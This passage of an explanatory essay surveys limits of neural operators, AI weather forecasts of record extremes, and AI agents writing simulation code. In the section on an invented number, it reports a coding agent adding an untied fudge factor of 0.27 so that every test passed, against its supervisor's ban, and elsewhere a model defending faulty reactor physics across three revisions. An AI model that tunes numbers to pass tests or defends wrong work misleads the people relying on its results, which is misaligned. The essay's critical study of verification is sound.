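Some failures happen because the network never receives the information it needs. If the middle of a copper bar and the middle of a plastic bar are heated to the same temperature, the temperatures along the two bars will be quite different a second later. A network given only the starting temperatures cannot predict both correctly. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2026) proves more generally that no operator that takes only the initial state can represent a family of problems with different coefficients or boundary conditions. When trained on a mixture of such problems, such an operator tends to predict an average that fits none of them.

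Some networks are built to infer the material from several earlier snapshots, and this can work. But they cannot infer that a boundary will change, such as a wall that somebody is about to heat, because the earlier snapshots contain no information about that decision.

Giving a network the missing inputs makes the problem solvable in principle, but still hard. Li and colleagues built a network that receives both the coefficients and the boundary conditions. They scored it by its mean squared error divided by the variance of the true solution, so always predicting the average would score about 1. On the heat equation, the network scored 0.004 when only the coefficients varied and 0.078 when only the boundary conditions did. When both varied, it scored 0.36, while the best competing method scored 0.87. A score of 0.36 means the typical error was about 60% of the solution's standard deviation.

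Results on industrial problems are similarly uneven. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025) used conventional software to simulate the hot rolling of metal slabs, the forming of sheet metal, the stresses in an electric motor's rotor and the cooling of electronics by a heatsink. For each problem, they divided the simulations by the input that experts considered most important, then trained networks on one range of that input and tested them on another. They also tried to adapt the networks to the new range by giving them its inputs, such as dimensions and temperatures, without the solutions.

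After adaptation, the best network for the rotor had an error of 0.044 inside the training range and 0.043 outside it. The best network for hot rolling had an error of 0.020 inside the range and 0.199 outside it. Without adaptation, its error outside the range would have been 0.261, so the new inputs helped but left most of the gap. Another network for hot rolling, Transolver, was nearly as accurate as the best one inside the range, with an error of 0.023, but its error outside the range was 0.679.

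Setinek and colleagues found that the networks performed worst where solutions in the new range differed most from those in the training range. This is little use as a warning, because an engineer would need the solutions in the new range to measure the difference.

An average over the whole part can also hide errors in the quantities engineers use. In sheet-metal forming, adaptation reduced Transolver's overall error from 0.072 to 0.055, but its error in the stress along the centre line, one such quantity, rose from 0.032 to 0.132.

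### Frequencies the network has never seen

Integration is a simple test of whether a network has learned a general rule. The integral of a wave with k cycles is another wave with k cycles and an amplitude proportional to 1/k. *Spectral Neural Operators* (2022) reports an experiment in which a Fourier neural operator (FNO) learned to integrate waves with 15 to 25 cycles but did poorly on waves with fewer cycles. The FNO had not learned the rule, since the same rule applies to those waves.

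Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, turned this weakness into a way of predicting failure. They studied Poisson's equation on a square whose opposite edges join up. Here too each wave in the input, or forcing, produces the same wave in the solution, with its amplitude divided by a number λ that grows as the square of the frequency. They trained a learned function h(λ) to stand in for 1/λ. The error in the solution's gradient is then exactly

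error² = Σ λ (1/λ − h(λ))² |f|²

where f is the amount of each wave in the forcing and the sum runs over all the waves. An error at some frequency does no harm if the forcing contains none of it, and a great deal if the forcing contains a lot.

They trained h on frequencies up to 12 and tested it on forcings that included frequencies up to 28. The error had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of forcing beyond the trained band, but only 0.31 with an estimate based on the trained band alone. In another experiment, where every frequency was inside the band, a more refined estimate that weighted h's known errors by the forcing predicted the actual error almost perfectly.

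That refined estimate requires the exact rule 1/λ, and anyone who has that rule can compute the solution without a network. The cruder warning, that much of the input lies at untrained frequencies, requires only the input and a record of the training data, so it could be useful for real simulators. It would probably be less precise for turbulent flow, where waves of different frequencies interact and create new ones. An input inside the trained band can then lead to a solution outside it.

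### Finer grids

Engineers would save a lot of computing if a network trained on coarse simulations could give accurate answers on fine grids. "Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations", which introduced the FNO, reported this ability, known as zero-shot super-resolution, and many other papers have reported it since.

In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on a coarse grid work on a finer one without retraining. They found this unreliable on three standard datasets, mainly because of aliasing. A grid with 16 points can represent waves of up to 8 cycles. A wave with 13 cycles, sampled at those points, looks exactly like one with 3. The coarse training data therefore misrepresents the faster waves, and on a finer grid the network fills the high frequencies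 with false detail.

A finer grid changes the spacing of the data and can also add new frequencies, so the researchers tested the two changes separately. They first changed the grid but filtered the data so that no new frequencies appeared, then kept the grid and allowed new frequencies. The FNOs failed both tests. Across different grids, a network's loss varied by a factor of about 2 for Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, and about 10 for Navier–Stokes, but hardly varied for flow through porous material. In Shikhman's tests on Navier–Stokes, changing the grid barely worsened the FNO's results, so the size of the effect must depend heavily on the data and the grids.

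Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that without further assumptions no method can succeed. They construct a set of very simple operators that agree at every point of the coarse grid and differ in between. One example is enough to learn the right answer on the coarse grid. On a grid m times finer, no learner can guarantee a mean squared error below

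(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

where a is the smallest size that the input can have. If a is 1 and the grid is twice as fine, that is 1/8, and it stays at 1/8 even with infinitely many coarse examples. The theorem applies to any learner, however clever, because the examples simply don't contain the answer.

Subedi and Tewari show that super-resolution is possible if the solution is known to be smooth enough that it cannot change by more than a fixed amount over a short distance. Its values between two grid points must then lie close to its values at those points. The resulting error depends on the error on the coarse grid and the gaps between its points. Heat flow and many similar processes have smooth solutions, and mathematicians can often prove this from the equation.

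### Long runs

To simulate something that changes over time, a network usually predicts one short step, takes its own output as the next input, and repeats. Its errors go round with it. Shikhman gives a bound on the result. If the error of a single step is at most ε, and the network can magnify a difference between two inputs by at most a factor L, then after m steps the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵐ⁻¹)

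With an error of 0.1% per step over 100 steps, the bound never exceeds 1% if L is 0.9, but it reaches 10% if L is 1 and 261% if L is 1.05, which is too large to guarantee anything. Whether a network is useful over a long run can therefore depend on L, which one-step tests don't measure. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of flame fronts and other systems, the FNO was the most accurate of Shikhman's three designs at the start but deteriorated most over long runs.

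Conventional solvers also feed their output back in as input and can become unstable. But their designers can use criteria, such as the limit on the time step in the diffusion example, to tell in advance when small errors will grow. Nobody has an equally simple rule for most trained networks.

### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy for a change of grid is to include some fine-grid cases in the training. Fine simulations take more compute than coarse ones, but Sakarvadia and colleagues found that mixing a few of them with many coarse ones gave good accuracy across grids. This approach needs a solver that can produce the fine cases. Adding the equation's residual to the loss, as in a PINN, needs no extra solutions, but it made their results worse. The less weight they gave the residual, the better the network did.

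Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, trained networks on simplified physics alongside the full problem. They had noticed that several published networks predicted fluid flow with errors of 0.008 to 0.056, but had errors of 0.133 to 0.308 on a simpler version of the same equation. These networks had learned to imitate solutions to the full equation without learning the simpler physics within it. For two-dimensional flow, Ma and colleagues dropped the pressure and viscosity terms, which reduced the computation needed for a simulation by a factor of about 25. They used half of their total computation on these simplified cases.

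For fluid flow at a viscosity five times higher than in training, the error fell from 0.083 to 0.022. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation it barely changed, from 0.0200 to 0.0197. The improvement on fluid flow only partly reflects better extrapolation, because the error at the original viscosity also fell, from 0.049 to 0.018. The method also improved predictions of real smoke plumes, whereas most of these studies did not test on real systems. It requires the full equation, a solver, and someone who can judge which terms to keep.

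*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPARK, a method that creates additional training examples. It does this using a dictionary of typical physical states, built from the training data together with quantities such as viscosity. On fluid flow at viscosities lower than any in training, SPARK's error was 0.077, against 0.171 for a Fourier neural operator. Inside the training range, the errors were 0.071 and 0.156, so both networks' errors were only 8 to 10% higher outside it. The test may not have been very demanding. The training viscosities went down to 10⁻⁸ and the new ones were 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰, and when viscosity is that low, reducing it further probably changes little that the grid can capture. SPARK also must be given the relevant physical quantities, and its new examples are blends of states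 in the training data.

Engineers can also fine-tune a trained network by continuing its training on cases from the new range. Xu and colleagues took three networks trained on global weather records and fine-tuned them on a collection of storm observations. With 40% of the storm data, one of them, PredRNN, had a 21% lower error than if it had started from scratch, but with all of the data it did 9% worse. When they added SPARK, fine-tuning helped every time, by 6 to 14%. The smallest sample in these trials was a fifth of the storm collection, a good deal more than a few cases. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar problems often took many new simulations.

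Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and check each prediction. They put it into the equation, calculate the residual, and use a conventional solver instead if the residual is too large. This check has a firm basis for Poisson's equation, because Dong and Cheng prove that a suitable measure of the residual equals the error in the solution's gradient. An engineer could therefore calculate that error without knowing the true solution. For other equations, the residual can be much less closely related to the error. The fading wave, for example, would pass the check if it faded slowly enough, because slower fading can make its residual arbitrarily small.

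All of these remedies become easier if an AI system can write and run solvers, since it can then produce training cases wherever the network is weak. But the network is then useful only if it saves time over running the solvers directly. Li and colleagues compared their network with a solver on a grid just coarse enough to match the network's accuracy, and found the network only about two times faster on the heat equation and four times faster on advection (another name for convection). That advantage could soon disappear if each new design required new training data, but the network would save time over millions of similar predictions.

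### A term that nobody included

A different problem arises when the equation itself is incomplete. Return to the substance that spreads through a material, and suppose that it lies in a strip of width a, with the concentration held at zero at both edges. A source of strength s inside the strip keeps adding more. After a long time the concentration at position x is

c = s x (a − x) / (2D)

which reaches sa²/(8D) in the middle. Now suppose that the engineer doesn't know about the source. Without s, the steady solution is zero everywhere.

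A PINN trained on the incomplete equation can reach that answer with a loss of exactly zero. A neural operator trained on a solver with the same omission will learn the same answer. Finer grids, low-compute cases with simplified physics, and examples blended from the training data will all agree with the wrong answer, because none of them contains the source. The residual check will show no error. Similarly, a network trained on the output of NASA's pre-Artemis I heat-shield model would have run faster than the model but missed the same char loss.

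A single measurement in the middle of the strip would reveal the error. If the engineer adds it to a PINN's loss, as part of M, the network can no longer satisfy both the equation and the measurement, so the loss stays high and she can tell that something is wrong. She can then add an unknown source s to the equation and estimate its value during training. But she first has to take a measurement where the source has a visible effect.

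Networks can also learn directly from measurements, as weather models largely do, and so pick up effects that nobody has written into an equation. The limits on extrapolation are then harder to overcome, because training examples of those effects under new conditions have to come from more measurements. If a known equation governed the new conditions, a solver could compute the examples instead.

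## Can AI weather models forecast events more extreme than any in their data?

Weather is a good test of how well learned simulators extrapolate, because forecasters get thousands of new test cases every day. The Orion spacecraft, by comparison, has returned from the Moon twice. AI weather models are trained on a few decades of past weather. Physics-based models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, and the same equations apply when the weather breaks a record. Both kinds of model forecast the same days, and anyone can compare their forecasts with the actual weather within two weeks.

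AI weather models still depend partly on physics-based ones. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. They also usually start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI has shifted the need for physics-based modelling without removing it.

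AI models usually forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models do. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, report that the AI model GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather.

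### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, made the first systematic test. For each small square of land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the period most of the AI models had learned from. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 that went beyond those values. A single heatwave can produce thousands of these records, so there were far fewer separate events.

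They compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The AI models generally did better when all days were counted, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The gap was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

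### Hiding the strongest cyclones

A year earlier, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) had trained FourCastNet, a weather model based on a kind of neural operator, without any data from moments when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Cyclones are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained other networks on data that kept those storms but left out the same number of ordinary samples. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

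The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures above 980 hPa for the whole five days. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from storms already stronger than any in their training data, the networks predicted weakening. Yet they predicted the storms' paths about as well as the other networks did, and their scores on global weather were also similar, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

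The researchers also removed strong cyclones from one ocean at a time. Networks trained without any from the Western Pacific, or without any from the North Atlantic, still forecast that the test storms in that ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. They had evidently learned something from strong cyclones in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had been in every training set, but these didn't help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. So training on equally low pressures was not enough without examples of a similar kind of storm.

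That result came from one older model and one type of weather, and some evidence points the other way. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates plausible rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm samples, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still produced storms in the withheld range. Its task was easier in one respect, because its developers set it to generate an extreme storm, while a forecasting model has to predict that one is coming.

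### Why a perfect average falls short

In October 2026 several groups challenged the idea of a cap, partly on statistical grounds. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimize the average squared error or a similar measure. The atmosphere is chaotic, so several outcomes are usually possible a few days ahead, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is their average.

Suppose a town's record is 39°C, and on certain days the best possible analysis gives equal chances of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44°C. An ideal forecast of the average is 40°C, which is above the record, so this forecaster can extrapolate. But if we grade the forecast only on the days that reached 42 or 44°C, it will be 2 or 4°C too low.

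| Days counted | Average temperature | Forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 40°C | 40°C | none |
| Record broken | 42°C | 40°C | 2°C |
| Record broken by more than 2°C | 43°C | 40°C | 3°C |
| Record broken by more than 4°C | 44°C | 40°C | 4°C |

The shortfall grows with the margin, much as in the GraphCast results, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. Selecting only the hot days removed the 36s and 38s that balanced the average. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal forecast of the average must fall short on cases selected for exceeding a threshold, and that raising the threshold can't shrink the shortfall in any given forecast situation. Statisticians call the wider problem the forecaster's dilemma, in which a forecaster whom the public judges only on disasters does best by always predicting disaster.

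This weakens the evidence for a cap, but it does not explain why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, suggest that HRES did well on records because it is a single simulation of one possible future, which does not shrink towards the average. But a model that picks one of the five temperatures at random does not shrink towards the average either, and its picks on the record-breaking days also average 40°C, so it falls short by the same amount. To do better on those days, a model needs either better information about which days will be hottest or a tendency to forecast heat too often.

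To address the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still performed better. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check and found that, for heat, which model performed best depended on which estimate of the actual weather they used.

### Misses and false alarms

Zhang co-authored one of the October papers, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, using the same reference data for all four. These are the results for HRES and two of the AI models, over lead times from one to ten days.

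| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat: HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat: GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat: Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind: HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind: GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind: Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

For heat, HRES missed fewer records partly because it forecast too many. It scored better when only the records that occurred were counted, because that score ignores false alarms. The AI models did much better at longer lead times on a score that counts both misses and false alarms, but that score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so it isn't neutral either. Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their size matched reality, and found that size accounted for most of the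 differences between models. The forecasts contained roughly the same information about coming records, except for Pangu-Weather's, which contained less.

Which error matters more depends on the user. Messori and colleagues describe an analysis of temperature and wind extremes in which HRES missed fewer extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss. ECMWF's own AI model was more valuable where protection costs more relative to that loss.

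### Comparing ensembles

An average is a poor way to warn people about rare events, so forecasting centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a record, the estimated chance of one is 20%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them directly with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues did this for four AI systems over land in 2022. Their main score covers both the chance of a record and its size, and includes days without one. Two days ahead, the AI systems' errors were 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for heat records and 34–41% lower for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

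They then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on how much that month's extreme varies from year to year. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI advantage grew to between 55 and 62%. This is weak evidence of extrapolation because only 28 cases passed the higher threshold, compared with 5,129 heat records in all, and some of the 28 probably belonged to the same heatwaves. The physics-based ensemble had also forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred, so the AI systems gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2, one of the best AI systems, did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

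The results for cold are more convincing. On the 203 cases at the same depth, WeatherNext 2 had about half the physics-based ensemble's error. For wind, one AI system beat the ensemble throughout. Two others were about 5% behind it in ten-day forecasts of the deepest records, and the fourth, a small version of a larger model, was behind everywhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the older single-forecast models, and HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever reference data they used. The wind weakness in the original study therefore looks much harder to explain away than the temperature weakness.

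Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, comparing two AI ensembles with a physics-based one. They found that 39–45% of record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for the other AI ensemble. But a simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut its figure to 9–16%. Most of its misses therefore came from ordinary errors in the ensemble's level and spread, which could be corrected using past forecasts alone. The corrected ensemble then predicted records too often, and the AI ensembles still beat it on scores that count false alarms.

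Even the list of records is uncertain. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts. Only 317,268 cases were in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when judged against the operational analysis, on which their developers had tuned them, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations helped resolve this, because the AI ensembles' errors in the probability of a record were 7 to 19% lower than the physics-based ensemble's when judged against them.

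### A local record is not new physics

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking events, although the evidence is narrow. Their review left out preprints, including the October replies. When those are included, the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records no longer holds, at least for temperature. Wessel and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

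The strongest storms remain a problem for AI models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, FGN, predicted a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 for which the two could be compared. But it underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. Poor extrapolation may not be the only cause, because ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds and networks trained on it can learn the same error.

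The October results are also weaker evidence about extrapolation than the word "record" suggests, because a record in these studies applies to one place and one month. Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, but a network trained on global data already had many examples of 40°C from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. The transfer of cyclone skill between oceans also fits this explanation.

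Forecasting a record-breaking hot day is different from predicting the unmodeled physics that worries engineers, because the air is subject to the same processes as on an ordinary hot day. On Artemis I, gas trapped in the heat shield cracked it in a way that the pre-flight tests had not reproduced. The closest match in weather is the experiment that removed strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, and the network failed without any sign of trouble. The newer ensembles may not fail in the same way, and Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that retrain models without the extremes.

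Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both suggest adding extreme events from physics-based simulations to the training data. This could work well for cyclones, because the simulations' equations already describe how condensing vapour drives a storm.

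## Can AI agents write conventional simulation code that is correct?

Physics-based simulations can supply extreme cases that no archive contains, but only if their code is correct. AI agents can now write such code in days. Its correctness depends heavily on whether the agent has a trusted answer to compare with its own.

### Matching a code that already works

The solver that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for Mishra-Sharma follows ordinary matter, dark matter, light and neutrinos through the early universe. It is also differentiable, meaning it can calculate how small changes in the inputs would affect its results. Specialists who built differentiable solvers with only some of these features typically needed months or years. Mishra-Sharma, who is not a specialist in this field, mostly left the agent to work alone.

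The agent had the source code of CLASS, an established code, and kept testing its own code against it. When the two disagreed, it could compare intermediate results to find where the difference began. Mishra-Sharma set a target of agreement within 0.1%, which is roughly how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard code. The agent's code came within 1% of CLASS on the main outputs. For a while the agent tested its code at only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could easily have missed errors that appear only at others.

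Agents also do well on routine, well-documented engineering problems. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) gave general-purpose coding agents 110 problems for OpenFOAM, a free program that simulates fluid flow. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106, meaning its computed flow closely matched a reference solution. The problems were variations on OpenFOAM's official tutorials, and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials it solved 89. Trial and error helped even more, though an agent can learn from a failed run only if it notices the failure. When the agent could run OpenFOAM's tools only twice, enough to build a grid and solve once, it solved 79 problems, compared with 106 when it was allowed up to ten runs.

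### An invented number that passed every test

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a harder project that built on Mishra-Sharma's solver. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent again had a reference solution, a code called CLASS-PT. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised the work and documented 15 issues. The agent resolved ten without help, mostly slips in units, ordering or transcription that produced a clear mismatch with CLASS-PT. Nguyen sped up the agent's fixes for two more by noticing numbers of the wrong size. The other three needed a physicist's judgement.

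All three concerned the blurring of a faint, regular pattern in the spacing of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left the pattern, and the galaxies' later motions have blurred it. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from the shift in its light, but the galaxy's motion also changes that shift, so the pattern looks more blurred along the line of sight than across it. In the correct formula, the exponent that sets the blurring is (1 + f)² times as large along the line of sight as across it, where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. For the period the project tested, f is about 0.7, which makes the exponent nearly three times as large.

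The agent had chosen a structure that handled direction with precomputed coefficients, which is correct only if the blurring is the same in every direction. It spent 33 sessions adjusting the coefficients, but each change that improved one output made another worse. Errors ranged from 8% to 86%, because no choice of coefficients could represent the real effect.

Nguyen told the agent, without saying why, that its design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. The agent stood by it. It had already surveyed the part of CLASS-PT that treats the blurring correctly, but it realized it needed that part only after Nguyen named the physical effect. It then rebuilt the calculation in a single session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

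Two of the nine outputs were still slightly off. The agent tried a range of multipliers on one term, found that 0.27 brought every output within 1%, and saved the change. All the tests passed, but the number 0.27 appears nowhere in CLASS-PT or in the theory. The agent had tuned it to one set of cosmological parameters at one point in cosmic history, and the predictions would have been wrong for others. Multiplying the small-angle pendulum formula by 1.04 would be a similar "repair". The formula would then give the right period at 45 degrees, but a period 4% too long for tiny swings and 12% too short at 90 degrees.

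Nguyen had banned such "fudge factors" from the start. The agent apparently didn't think the ban applied, because it described 0.27 as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen exposed the number by asking what it stood for, not through the project's tests at other parameter values. Setting it to zero pushed some errors above 1%, which showed that it was making up for a defect elsewhere. The proper fix, three lines of code with no tuned numbers, was in place within an hour of the agent's change.

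This is one project with one supervisor, who stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so we can't tell from it how often a physicist's hunches would have made things worse. A more capable agent might well have found the missing knowledge, since CLASS-PT contained the right formula. Worryingly, the agent was searching for whatever made the tests pass, and a designer that optimizes against a flawed simulator could do the same on a larger scale.

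### A reactor with the wrong chemistry

In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), the agents had no finished code to match. A researcher used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to model a furnace in which methane deposits graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, on copper foil. The researcher had a background in electrical engineering but no training in fluid mechanics or this kind of simulation. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, it never converged. Building it in six stages worked better but made the errors harder to see.

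If θ is the fraction of the foil that graphene covers, a simple version of the growth equation is

dθ/dt = R₁ (1 − θ) − R₂ θ

where R₁ is the rate of deposition on bare copper and R₂ the rate at which hydrogen strips graphene off again. Growth slows as the bare copper runs out, and the coverage settles at R₁/(R₁ + R₂), which was 0.95 in this case. Claude's first version omitted the factor (1 − θ), although the conversation had repeatedly covered self-limiting growth. A later version restored it but had the formula for gas density upside down. The simulated foil was then 98.5% covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast. The simulation converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was correct almost to rounding error.

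When the researcher questioned this, Claude defended it by comparing the speed of the reaction with the speed at which gas arrives, a standard argument in chemical engineering that was wrong here. When prompted further, Claude made the argument more elaborate, then reframed it and reached the same conclusion. Claude defended faulty physics across three revisions of the model, until a manual audit of the equations found the mistakes.

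Both companies' models also modelled the transport of methane as if the gas had constant density, although heating reduced its density to about a quarter. Methane then seemed to disappear near the foil, much as it would if graphene were growing there. GPT made a simpler mistake by setting the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second, when the flow rate and the tube's width implied 3.45. The error remained through 13 more prompts because the check at that stage covered only the shape of the flow.

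Simple checks would have caught all of this. With the reactions switched off, the methane should be uniform, so any depletion is an error. Dividing the amount of carbon in a full layer by the rate of deposition gives a growth time of minutes, so half a second is far too short. An expert would probably have tried such checks early. This is a single case study with a novice operator and models from spring 2026, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail in this way. It does show that asking an agent whether its equations are complete can make matters worse, because a fluent wrong explanation is hard for a beginner to reject.

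### How common are silent failures?

Larger tests give very different success rates. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 169 tasks in molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of individual atoms. Answers had to be within 5% of a reference value. The best agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, fully solved 21% of the easy tasks and 4% of the hard ones. Human experts got 87 of 95 quantities right on a sample of the simulations, though the agents were scored on whole tasks rather than single quantities.

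Most of these failures were obvious. Many runs ended with a syntax error or no answer, and the agents had only five minutes plus three times the reference simulation's running time. On easy tasks, the two best agents answered about a third of the time, and roughly 60% of those answers were right. On hard tasks, they answered about a quarter of the time, and only about one answer in six was right. They therefore gave wrong answers on 12 to 16% of the easy tasks and about 20% of the hard ones.

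Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, give an example of why the size of a mistake is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose a simulation should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). A step of 1 only wastes computing time, and a step of 10 crashes the simulation, so somebody notices. But a step of 3 lets the simulation finish with corrupted results.

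Park and colleagues built a system in which separate agents run each program and other models review the work. They used it to run a complete simulation of lithium moving through a battery electrolyte 30 times, and four of the runs ended in silent errors. A single GPT-5 agent with the same instructions made 12 silent errors in 30 runs. They had not tried to optimize the single agent, so the gap may overstate the benefit of their design.

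Familiarity with the problem seems to matter a lot. *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on fluid-flow problems with no matching tutorial. Adding fixed rules about which physical settings can go together raised accuracy from 26% to 51% with the older Gemini 2.5 models. Shi and Zhang's best agents also did much worse on 15 problems in COMSOL, a commercial simulation package, even though each answer was a single number that only had to be within 10% of the correct value.

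| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Fluid flows adapted from tutorials, with the tutorials supplied | 96% |
| Fluid flows without a matching tutorial (older models) | 51% |
| Problems in COMSOL | 33% |
| Molecular dynamics, easy | 21% |
| Molecular dynamics, hard | 4% |

The rates in the table aren't strictly comparable because the tests differ in their time limits, tools and tolerances. Benchmarks can also overstate or understate performance. Shi and Zhang point out that most engineering benchmarks count a simulation as a success if it runs, and on the OpenFOAM problems, scores based on this criterion differed by roughly 20 percentage points from scores based on checking the computed flow. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) found 262 defects in SciCode, a widely used test of scientific programming, and 192 of them caused it to reject correct solutions. Some older reports of poor performance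 therefore reflect bad tests. Published results also lag behind the models, so the newest systems would probably score higher on most of these tasks.

### What automated checks catch

An agent can test its own code, but it may choose the wrong tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 faulty programs that agents had written for finite-element analysis, a common way of calculating stresses in solid parts. Some agents had tested too few shapes or loads. Others had relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have. One program passed all of its agent's tests but failed all six benchmark tests. Because the review covers only failed programs, it gives no failure rate.

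Tests can also be too short. In *CLM-JAX* (2026), a new version of an established simulator of soil and vegetation, some differences from the original appeared only after a simulated year.

Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign, to see whether the tests fail. Agents can do this tedious work quickly. It exposes weak tests of existing code, but it can't show that necessary code is missing. Barnes thinks checking is replacing coding as the slow part of such projects, because an agent can write thousands of lines in minutes and a person may need weeks to verify them.

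Yang automated much of this checking with a "Judge" agent. Before the code runs, the Judge checks that the units agree, that the boundary and starting conditions are complete and consistent, and that the numerical method is stable. For the diffusion rule, it would reject any run in which D Δt/Δx² exceeded one half. These checks reduced silent failures from 42% to 6%. After the run, the Judge checks conservation laws, physical limits and how well the result satisfies the equations. Adding these checks left two silent failures among the 134 cases.

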